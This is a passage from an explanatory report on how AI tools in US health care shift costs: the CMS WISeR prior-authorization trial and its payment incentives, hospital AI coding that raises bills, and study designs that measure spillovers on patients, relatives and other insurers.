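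The Arkansas system divided a limited benefit among people who mostly would not recover, whereas nH Predict predicted when someone would. But the state, like an insurer, could count the hours it no longer paid for as a saving, whether or not anyone replaced them. If a relative took over the 24 hours a week that Dobbs lost, the work would be worth almost $25,000 a year at $20 an hour, and none of that would appear in the Medicaid budget.

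## WISeR: AI-assisted review in traditional Medicare

Idaho and Arkansas used software to limit what their Medicaid programs would pay for. Since January 2026, the federal government has been testing AI for a similar purpose in traditional Medicare. In a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain procedures.

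Traditional Medicare has rarely used prior authorization, which private plans have long relied on. In fiscal 2024, CMS received about two prior authorization requests for every 100 people in traditional Medicare, while Medicare Advantage insurers received about 170 for every 100 members, according to KFF. The Congressional Research Service, in *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025), ranks the WISeR trial among the largest expansions of prior authorization in traditional Medicare's history.

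### Which procedures need approval

The trial covers 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one company reviewing requests in each state. The list includes steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, arthroscopic surgery for knee arthritis, fusion of the neck vertebrae and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal. CMS chose services it considers prone to waste or fraud and for which Medicare already had written coverage criteria, according to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025). It left out emergency care and procedures that hospitals perform only on inpatients. Nursing facility stays are not on the list.

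A doctor can request approval in advance, or treat the patient first and send the bill. If the doctor treats first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays, and the doctor may go unpaid for work already done. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives the company three days to answer a request, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health.

Software can approve a request on its own, but a clinician must review every refusal. Virtix Health, the company that reviews requests in Washington, says in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that "no patient is denied care by an algorithm." As with nH Predict, the software may still influence the clinician, who may know that it did not approve the request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the trial, cites research showing that AI recommendations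 often affect human decisions. Little is known about how the companies' systems work.

### How the companies earn money

Medicare reimburses its regular claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, as Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. WISeR companies instead receive a share of what Medicare does not spend. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for refusing a request in advance is

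payment = average Medicare spending on the procedure × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier

The average comes from past spending in the region and includes services that doctors usually bill along with the procedure. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare would have refused anyway, which is 3 percent in CMS's example. The payment rate can reach 20 percent, according to EFF. The quality multiplier depends on how accurate and timely the company's decisions are.

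An approval earns the company nothing. CMS argues that the formula still discourages wrongful refusals. A company receives only one payment per patient and procedure, however many times the doctor resubmits the request, and it has to pay for every review. It also loses the payment if the doctor resubmits successfully or wins an appeal.

These safeguards have gaps. A low quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5 to 10 percent, according to a CMS guide that EFF obtained. A company that lost the full 10 percent would still earn more than before if it had refused 12 percent more requests. CMS can also withhold payments or end the company's participation, which may be a stronger deterrent.

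The appeal safeguard works only if the patient has the procedure, because a doctor can formally appeal a refused bill but not a refused request. To appeal, the doctor has to perform the procedure without knowing whether Medicare will pay, and the patient may have to accept responsibility for the cost. If the patient gives up on the procedure, there is no bill to appeal and the company keeps its payment.

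### One refused procedure

Suppose the widow with the broken hip has traditional Medicare and later fractures a vertebra. Her doctor wants to inject cement into the bone, a procedure that is one of the 13 services. Medicare would normally spend $6,000 on it, a figure chosen for illustration. At a 3 percent discount, a 20 percent payment rate and no quality penalty, the company receives $1,164 for refusing the procedure, and Medicare saves the remaining $4,836.

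If the procedure would not have helped her, Medicare keeps that saving and she avoids the risks of surgery. But suppose it would have let her walk again, and without it she stays in bed, loses strength and falls. She then needs another hospital stay at $14,550, followed by a nursing facility stay at the average of $20,970. Medicare pays for most of both stays, and the company keeps its $1,164 without contributing to either.

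| Who gains or loses from the refusal | If she did not need the procedure | If she did, and later needs hospital and nursing care |
|---|---|---|
| WISeR company | Gain of $1,164 | Gain of $1,164 |
| Traditional Medicare | Gain of $4,836 | Loss of $30,684 |
| A private plan that reviews its own requests | Gain of $6,000 | Loss of $29,520 |

*One refused $6,000 procedure, before the cost of the review and the patient's share of the bills, with the same prices for Medicare and the plan.*

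At these prices, Medicare would lose money on average if more than about 14 percent of refusals led to such a hospital and nursing stay. For a private plan, the threshold would be about 17 percent. The company would profit however often refusals led to these stays, as long as nobody reversed the refusals.

A private plan therefore has more reason than a WISeR company to avoid this kind of mistake. It can avoid some of the later cost if it shortens the nursing stay or if the widow moves to traditional Medicare, but it can't count on either. CMS acknowledges in its request for applications that the trial "does not hold participants accountable for the total cost of care".

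CMS has a reason to look for later costs, because Medicare pays them. It plans an independent evaluation of total spending and quality, and it may track hospital stays, emergency visits, deaths and whether patients turn to surgery or pain medicines after a refusal. For now, these outcomes do not affect what the companies earn.

### The agency's case for the trial

CMS starts from estimates that a quarter of American health spending is waste, but the figure for the kind of care WISeR targets is much smaller. MedPAC estimated that traditional Medicare spent $1.9 to $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022, a tiny part of the program's total spending. An unnecessary operation can also injure the patient, so the benefit of preventing one is greater than the money saved.

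Traditional Medicare's earlier experience with prior authorization provides some support for WISeR. CMS reports that it spent $51 million on five outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, in the last six months of 2019, and $35 million in the same months of 2023, after it had begun requiring approval. Other changes during the pandemic could explain part of that drop. The evidence on prior authorization for repeated, scheduled ambulance rides is more useful because evaluators also looked for harm. Spending fell, and they found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths, even though some patients had been refused rides.

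CMS also expects AI to make reviews faster. Its request for applications cites a trial by Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts in which an automated system processed 88 percent of requests for hip and knee procedures immediately. If software can approve most valid requests within minutes, doctors lose little time. CMS plans to exempt doctors and suppliers with high approval rates from review, and has proposed a threshold of 90 percent.

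### Delays and refusals in the first months

*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle rancher in Oklahoma who had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. In February 2026, he arrived to learn that he now needed approval. He went home and returned about a month later for the injection. The two round trips took 10 hours of driving. His clinic then asked him to make a third trip to fill out a form about how he felt, which he had not done.

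Hospitals in Washington reported longer waits. The University of Washington's medical system was waiting 15 to 20 days for approval in April, even for urgent requests, according to a report from Senator Cantwell's office. In a survey of 16 hospitals by the state hospital association, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. Hospitals have an interest in fewer reviews, and the survey has no comparison group, but CMS's records also show delays.

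EFF obtained about 1,000 pages of those records and published them in September. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days. In October, CMS released letters it had sent to four of the six companies between January and March.

| State | Company | Problem CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
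| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal still not working after a one-month extension |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | None in the released letters |
| Texas | Cohere Health | None in the released letters |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of refusals that CMS questioned |

*Problems in CMS's letters to the companies, from Hanson's account.*

Many of these failures had little to do with AI. Genzeon accepted responsibility for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start. The process also has a built-in delay, because a doctor can't be paid without a tracking number from Medicare's regular claims contractor, which Virtix says takes another 48 to 72 hours after its decision.

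Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It said it would approve every request until the software was ready, because CMS had decided not to delay the trial. If it did, Ohio's early approval rate would not measure the accuracy of Innovaccer's AI.

Elsewhere, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved, according to EFF. By comparison, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 7.7 percent of all requests in 2024. A higher rate was to be expected in the trial because CMS had picked services that doctors often misuse, and some requests probably lacked documents that doctors did not yet know they had to send. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS office running the trial, said he expected approval rates to differ at first from those in Medicare Advantage, according to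 PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

Doctors in Ohio wrote that patients had cried in pain while waiting for approval, but Hanson notes that CMS's letters do not establish whether patients lost care they needed. Spending figures will also be hard to interpret, because part of the drop in the six states would have happened without any reviews. A separate Medicare change should cut spending on skin substitutes by 90 percent, or nearly $20 billion a year, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*.

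Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called excessive delays unacceptable and promised to work with Cantwell's office on them, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays*. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the trial to Congress before it began. In June, a House committee approved a ban on funding the trial, but that bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on December 11. CMS may still expand the trial, and a 2025 planning document that EFF published lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Delays in some of that care would be more dangerous than delays in the first 13 services.

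### What review costs hospitals and doctors

Preparing requests, finding records and arguing over refusals also takes staff time. Washington's hospitals told their association that they had added staff for this work. The total cost of this work under WISeR is unknown, but two economic studies measured similar costs in other parts of Medicare, and both found that review saved much more than it cost to administer.

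Maggie Shi, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied Medicare's recovery audits in *Monitoring for Waste* (2024). Private companies examined hospital stays that Medicare had already paid for and took back the money if the patient had not needed to be admitted. Like WISeR companies, they kept a share of what they recovered. Each company covered one region, and some audited much more aggressively than others. Shi compared nearby hospitals on opposite sides of a regional border, before and after audits expanded in 2011.

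Each dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29. Most of the savings came from admissions that hospitals stopped making, rather than from money the auditors took back. For every $1,000 Medicare saved, hospitals spent roughly $200 on compliance, while the audits cost Medicare about $40. Hospitals spent much of that $200 at the start, including on software that checks whether an admission meets Medicare's criteria.

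Shi tested whether these audits harmed patients by using a later rule that largely exempted stays spanning two midnights. A patient who reached the emergency department just after midnight had to stay almost a day longer to qualify than one who arrived just before, so admitting the later patient carried more risk of an audit. Hospitals became less likely to admit patients who arrived just after midnight, but Shi found no evidence that their health suffered.

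This is good evidence that paying reviewers from savings doesn't always harm patients. But hospitals could still treat patients they did not admit, often as outpatients in the same building, whereas a patient whose WISeR request is not approved may not get the procedure at all.

*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (2023), by Zarek Brot-Goldberg, Samantha Burn and colleagues, is closer to WISeR because it concerns approval before treatment. Medicare randomly assigns many low-income people to a default drug plan, and plans differ in which drugs require authorization. Similar people can therefore face different rules for the same drug by chance. Requiring authorization reduced use of a drug by 26.8 percent. About half of the people deterred took a related drug instead, and the other half took none.

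Prior authorization saved $96 in drug spending per person per year, or 3.6 percent, and generated about $10 in paperwork costs. That favors review if the patients who went without a drug did not need it. If some did need it, the $96 would not show the harm, because it excludes hospital care. Like WISeR companies, these drug plans do not pay when a patient who goes without medicine ends up in hospital, because traditional Medicare covers the stay.

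WISeR could cost more to run than the audits Shi studied. At the highest payment rate, a company receives $194 for each $1,000 of spending it refuses. If compliance costs doctors and hospitals another $200, administration would take almost $400 of the $1,000, although some of the company's payment would be profit. Administration would take a smaller share of the savings if doctors stopped proposing unnecessary procedures, because Medicare would save money without paying a company for a refusal. Such deterrence was the main source of savings in the hospital audits, but WISeR companies earn nothing from it.

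## Billing software in hospitals and the people who pay premiums

Hospitals use AI to collect more money, just as insurers use it to pay out less. If software lets a hospital bill more for the same care, the insurer pays the difference first. Employers and workers may then pay it through higher premiums, although they had no say in the hospital's choice of software.

Two kinds of software affect hospital bills. An ambient scribe listens to the doctor and patient and drafts the medical note. A coding tool scans notes, laboratory results and past illnesses, and proposes diagnoses for the bill. In a fall 2024 survey of 43 nonprofit hospital organizations, 60 percent were testing or fully using scribes and 45 percent autonomous coding, as Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues note in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (2026).

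### How one more diagnosis raises the bill

Private insurers mostly pay for hospital stays by diagnosis group, as Medicare does. Many operations have more than one group, with a higher payment weight for patients who have a complication or a second illness. A hospital can qualify for the higher weight by listing a secondary diagnosis.

Suppose the widow's daughter, who has insurance through her job, has major bowel surgery. A blood test the next morning shows mild anemia. Her doctor repeats the test, sees that she is recovering and sends her home on schedule. Her stay has an illustrative weight of 1.7 without the anemia on the bill and 2.5 with it. Her insurer pays a base rate of $10,900, about 1.5 times Medicare's.

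without the diagnosis: 1.7 × $10,900 = $18,530

with the diagnosis: 2.5 × $10,900 = $27,250

The hospital collects $8,720 more for the same operation and length of stay. If the daughter owes 20 percent of the bill and has not reached her plan's yearly out-of-pocket limit, she pays $1,744 of the increase and the insurer pays the rest.

A higher weight is meant to cover the extra care that patients with complications usually need, and many of those patients were visibly ill. If software adds patients whose only sign of illness is one low test result, the hospital receives money for treatment those patients don't need. This differs from upcoding, which means billing for a more serious condition than the patient has, because the diagnosis here may be correct.

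### The Blue Cross estimate

In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose 31 member insurers cover more than 100 million people, estimated that more complex coding had added $942 million to their hospital costs over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of that (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose 55 percent in under three years. Diagnoses of anemia also rose, but blood transfusions did not.

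The association's members pay these bills, so they have an interest in showing that the bills are too high. Its earlier brief, by Wennberg and colleagues, explains how it calculated the cost of more complex coding between 2022 and 2025:

added spending = actual cost of hospital stays − their cost if the share of complex cases had stayed at its starting level

If the number of bowel surgery patients with a recorded complication rose from 500 to 550 per 1,000, and each of them cost $8,720 more than a patient without one, spending would rise by $436,000. This calculation excludes the effect of rising prices, but it includes every increase in recorded complexity, whether it comes from AI, human coders or sicker patients.

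To check whether patients were sicker, Wennberg and colleagues looked at treatment in hospitals where diagnoses of anemia after childbirth had grown by at least 30 percent. Between mid-2022 and early 2025, the share of maternity stays with the diagnosis rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent in these hospitals, while the share with a transfusion rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. One insurer then audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of maternity stays. Fewer than 20 percent of the cases it examined met the clinical criteria for anemia.

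The audit is the best evidence of improper billing, but an insurer conducted it, at a hospital system that stood out for its growth. The transfusion figures are weaker evidence because mild anemia may need only iron or monitoring. They suggest that the additional patients cost little more to treat, not that their diagnoses were wrong.

The link to AI is weaker still. Wennberg and colleagues grouped hospitals by how fast their coding changed and did not identify which ones used AI. DHInsights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026) also notes this gap. Wennberg and colleagues cite studies that found the same upward trend between 2012 and 2019, before hospitals had generative AI. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* describes a review of hospitals that had publicly disclosed using AI, or whose vendors had. That review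 comes closer to testing the link, but these hospitals may differ from others in many other ways.

The association's staff concede some of this. Luke Chalker, a senior vice president, told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity", according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, said there might be "an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding was more likely, Muoio reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (2026).

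### What hospitals and billing companies reply

Hospitals say their patients really are sicker. AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an aging population, more chronic disease, new coding rules and the shift of simpler cases to outpatient care, which leaves harder ones in hospital. These trends probably explain part of the increase. But they should affect most hospitals gradually, and in the 10 percent of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest, it grew three times as much as in the rest.

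In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, LaPointe (2026) reports that companies selling the software say it corrects years of incomplete records and blame the billing system. These companies profit when hospitals buy their tools, but Wennberg and colleagues' own figures partly support them. The fast-growing hospitals initially recorded a smaller share of complex cases than the others, at 46.8 percent compared with 51.2 percent. By early 2025 they had overtaken the others, at 59.8 percent compared with 55.4 percent.

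About two-thirds of the increase at the fast-growing hospitals therefore only brought them up to the others' level. For anemia after childbirth, the share is about half. If the other hospitals' records were accurate, catching up could explain that much of the growth, but not the rest. The calculation is rough because hospitals selected for fast growth will tend to have started low.

A hospital can also catch up in recording diagnoses without using AI. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* notes that not all hospitals have documentation specialists review births, and that those that do often record anemia, especially after cesarean sections. A hospital that extended these reviews to its maternity ward could produce the pattern Blue Cross found.

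Vendors' marketing suggests that the tools do more than tidy up records. One company advertises an additional $13,000 a year per clinician from its scribe, and another promises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent on its coding tool, according to Wennberg and colleagues. These claims may be exaggerated, but they show that vendors expect hospitals to want a financial return from the tools.

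### The PwC survey and the search for independent evidence

In 2026 the consulting firm PwC surveyed and interviewed actuaries at 27 health plans with more than 103 million members in employer coverage (AJMC, 2026). Becker's *Health insurance costs to hit 17-year high in 2027* reports that nearly 70 percent of the plans ranked hospitals' and doctors' use of AI documentation and coding tools among the three main causes of rising costs, and about 20 percent ranked it first. The plans expected commercial health costs to rise 9 percent in 2027, according to Olsen's *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (2026).

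The survey records insurers' opinions, and insurers would rather blame hospitals than themselves for higher premiums. It also probably includes some Blue Cross companies, so it doesn't independently confirm their study. PwC's *Medical cost trend* ranks each force by how far it could push costs above their past trend, so a new pressure can rank above a larger one that has been growing steadily for years. According to Fortune (2026), one of the report's authors said labor and supplies still account for more of the increase than AI does.

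The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates health technology and is neither an insurer nor a hospital, also concluded that AI is increasing what hospitals and doctors bill. But PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) draws on a workshop with executives from insurers, hospitals and technology companies, and notes that the full effect does not yet show in claims data. At one health system it describes, an AI scribe increased the number of visits billed at the top level by 5 percent and at the next level by 7 percent. Revenue rose by $1,004 per clinician per month, according to research that the scribe's maker distributes. By another estimate PHTI cites, scribes save a physician only about two hours a year, so higher billing may add more to their financial appeal than the time saved.

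No independent researchers appear to have published a national estimate of what AI coding costs. They could make one by finding out when each hospital started using its software, comparing the change in its bills with the change at hospitals that had not yet started, and having outside clinicians check a random sample of records.

### Why both sides keep buying software

Insurers respond with their own software. Some use it for downcoding, or paying for a less complex case than the hospital or doctor billed. AHA says insurers often do this automatically, without reading the medical record. Chalker told CNBC that a qualified person reviews any clinical denial. AAOS (2025), an association of orthopedic surgeons, objects that insurers do not explain how they adjust claims. It also fears that doctors will bill too little to avoid disputes.

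Downcoding can also harm hospitals and practices that never bought a coding tool. If an insurer cuts payment for all complex visits, a rural clinic with handwritten notes loses money because of other clinics' software. PHTI reports that providers without the tools tend to be smaller, rural or independent.

Insurers and providers also use AI against each other in prior authorization. Each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the hospital or doctor $20 to $30, according to PHTI, or roughly $70 in total. AI can make each round cheaper, but that could lead to more rounds. If it halved the cost per round and tripled the number of rounds, the total would rise from $70 to $105. Participants in PHTI's workshop described "bot wars", in which automated messages multiplied.

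Both sides can lose money this way even if each makes a sensible decision. Suppose a hospital can buy coding software for $1 million a year that adds $5 million to its bills, the return that one vendor advertises. The insurer can buy review software for the same price. If the hospital has no coding software, the review cuts the insurer's payments by $3 million. If the hospital has it, the review finds more doubtful diagnoses and cuts payments by $5 million.

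| | Insurer buys no software | Insurer buys review software |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital buys no software** | Hospital $0; insurer $0 | Hospital −$3 million; insurer +$2 million |
| **Hospital buys coding software** | Hospital +$4 million; insurer −$5 million | Hospital −$1 million; insurer −$1 million |

*Yearly gain or loss for each side, compared with neither buying software. The figures are illustrative.*

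The hospital is better off buying the software whether or not the insurer does. It gains $4 million instead of nothing if the insurer has no software, and loses $1 million instead of $3 million if the insurer has it. The insurer is also better off buying in either case. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both buy and each ends up $1 million worse off than if neither had.

The result depends on assuming that the software only moves money. If each tool also saved its owner $1.5 million in staff time, both sides would be better off with the software. More accurate records might also help doctors plan care, as the AHA argues, or direct money to hospitals with sicker patients. False diagnoses would do the opposite, since they can stay in a patient's medical record.

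Insurers also gain from recording diagnoses. The government pays Medicare Advantage plans more for sicker members, and the AHA cites a 2025 MedPAC finding that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to the plans. Those overpayments are more than 40 times the Blue Cross estimate for two years of hospital coding, and taxpayers bear much of the cost.

### From the hospital's bill to workers' pay

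Insurers set premiums in advance, so an unexpected rise in hospital bills first reduces their profits. They then raise the next year's premiums, and PHTI notes that they may also raise premiums when they expect higher bills. Many large employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them, so these employers bear the cost immediately.

The amount per person appears small so far. Spread over 100 million people, $942 million in two years is less than $5 a person per year, or under $20 for a family of four. The amount is larger using figures from Wennberg and colleagues, who attribute about 20 percent of a 9 percent rise in hospital costs per member in 2024 to coding. That is 1.8 percent of those costs, or about $90 for a family whose coverage costs $25,000 a year, if a fifth of that goes to hospital stays.

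Both estimates come from Blue Cross data, and the second is almost five times the first, so neither is a reliable guide to premiums. Even $90 would be a small part of the $2,250 that a 9 percent increase would add to the family's coverage. But both estimates leave out outpatient visits. In March, Blue Cross estimated that AI-enabled coding might account for at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending, compared with $663 million for hospital stays, according to Roy and S K.

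Workers pay part of a premium directly, and employers may recover their share by holding down wages. Affordable Care NC (2026), an advocacy coalition in North Carolina, says AI-driven billing leads to smaller paychecks but offers no evidence. The claim is plausible because the research on hospital mergers described earlier found that employers cut their payrolls when health spending rose. No study appears to have tested whether AI coding has the same effect.

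Most of the $942 million is a transfer from insurers, and the people who fund them, to hospitals. The resource cost is what both sides spend trying to raise or limit payments, including spending on software, coders, reviewers and appeals. If hospitals spent one dollar for every five they gained, as the vendor's advertised return implies, their software cost about $190 million. They paid that out of the $942 million, so adding the two figures would count it twice. Insurers' spending on review is an additional cost. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that the tools on both sides are "very expensive" and have nothing to do with appropriate care.

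AI could still save more than the contest costs. PHTI cites an estimate that administrative complexity wastes $266 billion a year in American health care, so eliminating 1 percent of that waste would save almost $2.7 billion a year. Insurers and vendors report that AI speeds up some steps of prior authorization, but PHTI found no evidence yet that it lowers the average cost of a claim once the price of the software is included.

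## How to measure a system's effects on people outside the firm

Hospitals and insurers judge their software mainly by its effect on their own finances. The companies in the Senate investigation tested tools before adopting them and recorded how long reviews took, how many requests reviewers denied and how much the company saved. In March 2022, CVS gave low priority to a plan to require prior authorization less often because the lost savings were "too large to move forward", according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. That December, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored whether machine learning could predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed.

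None of these measures would change if a hospital kept a patient two days longer or a daughter missed a week of work. A shorter review saves the insurer's staff time whether the decision is right or wrong.

### Why an accurate forecast can still be harmful

A forecast can change how long patients stay, so its accuracy is not a neutral test. Suppose a program forecasts 17 days for three patients, who need 12, 17 and 28 days to recover. If all three stay as long as they need, the forecast is wrong by an average of 5.3 days. If the plan stops paying on day 17 and the third patient goes home 11 days too soon, the average error falls to 1.7 days.

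Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) explain in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that this problem is general in medicine. A prediction can lead to a decision that harms the patient, and the harm then makes the prediction come true. Retesting the model after its introduction would not reveal the mistake.

Measuring harm requires knowing what would have happened without the forecast. Researchers usually estimate this from a comparison group, such as similar patients whose insurer does not use the software, but the software may change that group's care too.

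### When the comparison group changes

Economists and statisticians call this problem interference. It occurs when an intervention on one person or firm changes outcomes in the comparison group. A nursing facility that gets used to discharging one insurer's patients around day 17 may start planning earlier discharges for everyone. A researcher who compares that insurer's patients with the facility's other patients would then find little difference, even if the insurer's software had shortened every stay.

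Medicare's joint-replacement experiment shows how large the error can be, because hospitals also changed how they treated members of private Medicare Advantage plans, whom the new payment rules did not cover. J-PAL's summary, *The Spillover Effects of a Nationwide Medicare Bundled Payment Reform*, compares the 67 metropolitan areas under the new rules with 104 others. The share of patients going to a facility after surgery fell by 3.4 percentage points in traditional Medicare and 3.3 points in Medicare Advantage.

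If the researchers had used Medicare Advantage patients at the same hospitals as the comparison group, they would have estimated an effect of only 0.1 points. They avoided this by comparing whole regions. Spillovers were larger at hospitals that treated more of the targeted patients, which suggests that hospitals reorganized discharges once and then used the new system for everyone.

Comparing regions does not help if doctors work in more than one of them. In a conference presentation, *Practice-Style Spillovers from Bundled Payment Reform*, Zeng (2026) studied surgeons in New York State who operated both in regions with new payment rules and in regions without them. In the regions without the rules, the share of these surgeons' patients who went home with home health care rose relative to other surgeons' patients, by 11.4 percentage points for Medicare patients and 15.1 points for privately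 insured patients.

Zeng then removed these surgeons' patients, and those of colleagues who operated with them, from the comparison group and estimated the experiment's effects again.

| Change in the share of patients | Ordinary comparison | After removing connected surgeons | Increase in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, home without services | −4.3 points | −7.8 points | 81% |
| Medicare, home health care | +5.7 points | +6.8 points | 19% |
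| Private insurance, home without services | −9.3 points | −14.2 points | 53% |
| Private insurance, home health care | +10.8 points | +12.8 points | 19% |

*Estimated effects of the joint-replacement experiment in New York, from Zeng's figures.*

Zeng concludes that ordinary comparisons understate the effects by 40 to 50 percent. Zeng multiplies the ordinary estimate by 1.45. By this calculation, the true effect is about 45 percent larger than the ordinary estimate, which misses about 31 percent of the true effect.

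Surgeons who crossed regional boundaries probably don't explain all of the 3.5-point change in the estimate. They had only 613 patients in 2013 and 2014, or about 1,500 over five years at the same rate, while Zeng removed 28,140 Medicare patients. If the crossing surgeons' patients made up 5 percent of the comparison group, a 5.1-point fall in their rate of going home without services would lower the group's average by about 0.3 points. The care of their colleagues' Medicare patients did not change significantly, so most of the change in the estimate may come from chance or from comparing different hospitals. The study is good evidence that doctors carry habits across boundaries, but it only weakly supports a correction of 45 percent.

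Private plans can also change care for people in traditional Medicare. Fangli Geng and colleagues at Harvard and Brown studied patients with heart failure, strokes and hip fractures. Traditional Medicare patients were less likely to receive post-acute care where Medicare Advantage's market share was 10 percentage points higher, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Advantage Has 'Spillover' Effects on Postacute Care* (2023). The difference was not statistically significant for hip fracture patients. More than 80 percent of them still went to a nursing or rehabilitation facility, reports McKnight's Long-Term Care News, probably because they need intensive care right away.

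Readmissions and deaths within 30 days were no higher in these markets, so the spillover may have been beneficial. But the study did not measure the hours relatives spent on care, and Geng and colleagues warn that facilities could lose money and close, which would affect patients of every insurer.

These results complicate the reassuring study by Roy and colleagues, who used people in traditional Medicare as their comparison group. If the growth of private plans also shortened those people's stays, the plans' full effect was larger than the 6.3 days the study reports. The comparison would also have missed any harm that both groups shared.

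Payment formulas can also connect traditional Medicare and private plans, since traditional Medicare's spending in a county affects the plans' benchmarks. In *Spillover Effects between Medicare Programs*, Abraham, Cappello and Coskun (2026) separate this link from changes in how doctors practice by studying a program that rewards groups of doctors and hospitals for reducing traditional Medicare's spending. With the benchmark held constant, a 1 percent increase in a private plan's exposure to the program still lowered the plan's expected costs by about 0.34 percent. That estimate excludes 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

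Spillovers don't always occur, though. *Spending Changes After Moving to Areas With Greater ACO Participation*, a study of the same kind of program, reports little effect on hospital spending for patients outside it. Findings on the joint-replacement experiment are also mixed. Kim and Jacobson (2025), in *The spillover effects of Medicare’s comprehensive care for joint replacement (CJR) model*, found spillovers in California but cite two studies of insurance claims that found none. Evaluators therefore have to measure spillovers each time rather than apply a standard correction.

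Spillovers in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In 2008, hospitals in the northwest of England began receiving bonuses for better care of patients with certain conditions, including heart attacks and pneumonia. *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives* (Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) examines emergency patients with other conditions. Deaths rose by 0.32 percentage points among those whose doctors had no exposure to the bonuses, possibly because hospitals moved resources away from them. But for each additional targeted patient a doctor treated per quarter, deaths among that doctor's other patients fell by 0.008 percentage points, which suggests that doctors learned from the program. The overall change was small and not statistically significant.

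When hospitals assign staff to fight one insurer's denials, patients of other insurers might wait longer for a discharge planner, or they might benefit from a better discharge system.

### Three ways to design a study

One solution is to randomize whole regions. An insurer would introduce the forecast in randomly chosen hospital markets and not in others. Researchers would then measure outcomes for everyone in both groups of markets, including other insurers' patients, relatives and the state Medicaid program. Before the markets are chosen, researchers could map where doctors work and treat closely connected markets as one, which would reduce the problem Zeng describes.

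The drawback is that patients in the same region resemble one another, so a study with many patients in a few regions contains less information than it appears to. A standard approximation is

effective sample = patients ÷ (1 + (patients per region − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how similar outcomes are within a region, from 0 to 1. The national joint-replacement study had about 400,000 patients in 171 areas. If ρ is 0.01, an assumed value, they provide as much information as about 16,400 unrelated patients. Kim and Jacobson had almost 313,000 hospital stays but only 26 areas, so their effective sample would be about 2,600.

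Only three of those 26 areas had the new payment rules. Kim and Jacobson first estimated that hospital stays for Medicare Advantage patients became 2 percent longer, with a margin of error of about 1 point. After they allowed for the small number of areas, the data were consistent with anything from a 16 percent decrease to a 17 percent increase.

A single insurer's effects are also hard to detect in market averages. If its members make up 10 percent of a market's nursing patients, cutting their stays by six days lowers the market's average by only 0.6 days. Effects on hospitals and Medicaid would be diluted in the same way. A contractor that works for several insurers, such as naviHealth, could change care for a larger share of patients.

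Randomizing in two stages measures the direct effect and the spillover separately. The insurer first chooses markets at random, then, within some of those markets, randomly chooses which case managers receive the forecast. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Group | Average nursing stay |
|---|---|
| Markets where no case manager sees a forecast | 25 days |
| Mixed markets, patients whose case manager sees no forecast | 23 days |
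| Mixed markets, patients whose case manager sees a forecast | 19 days |

*Invented results from a two-stage experiment.*

Comparing patients within the mixed markets would suggest that the forecast shortens stays by four days. Comparing them with patients in markets without forecasts shows that the full effect is six days, and that other patients' stays also fell by two. An ordinary one-stage trial could not detect those two days.

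The insurer could also vary the share of case managers who see the forecast, for example 25, 50 or 75 percent. The share matters for hospitals because the harm from having patients waiting is much greater once beds run short.

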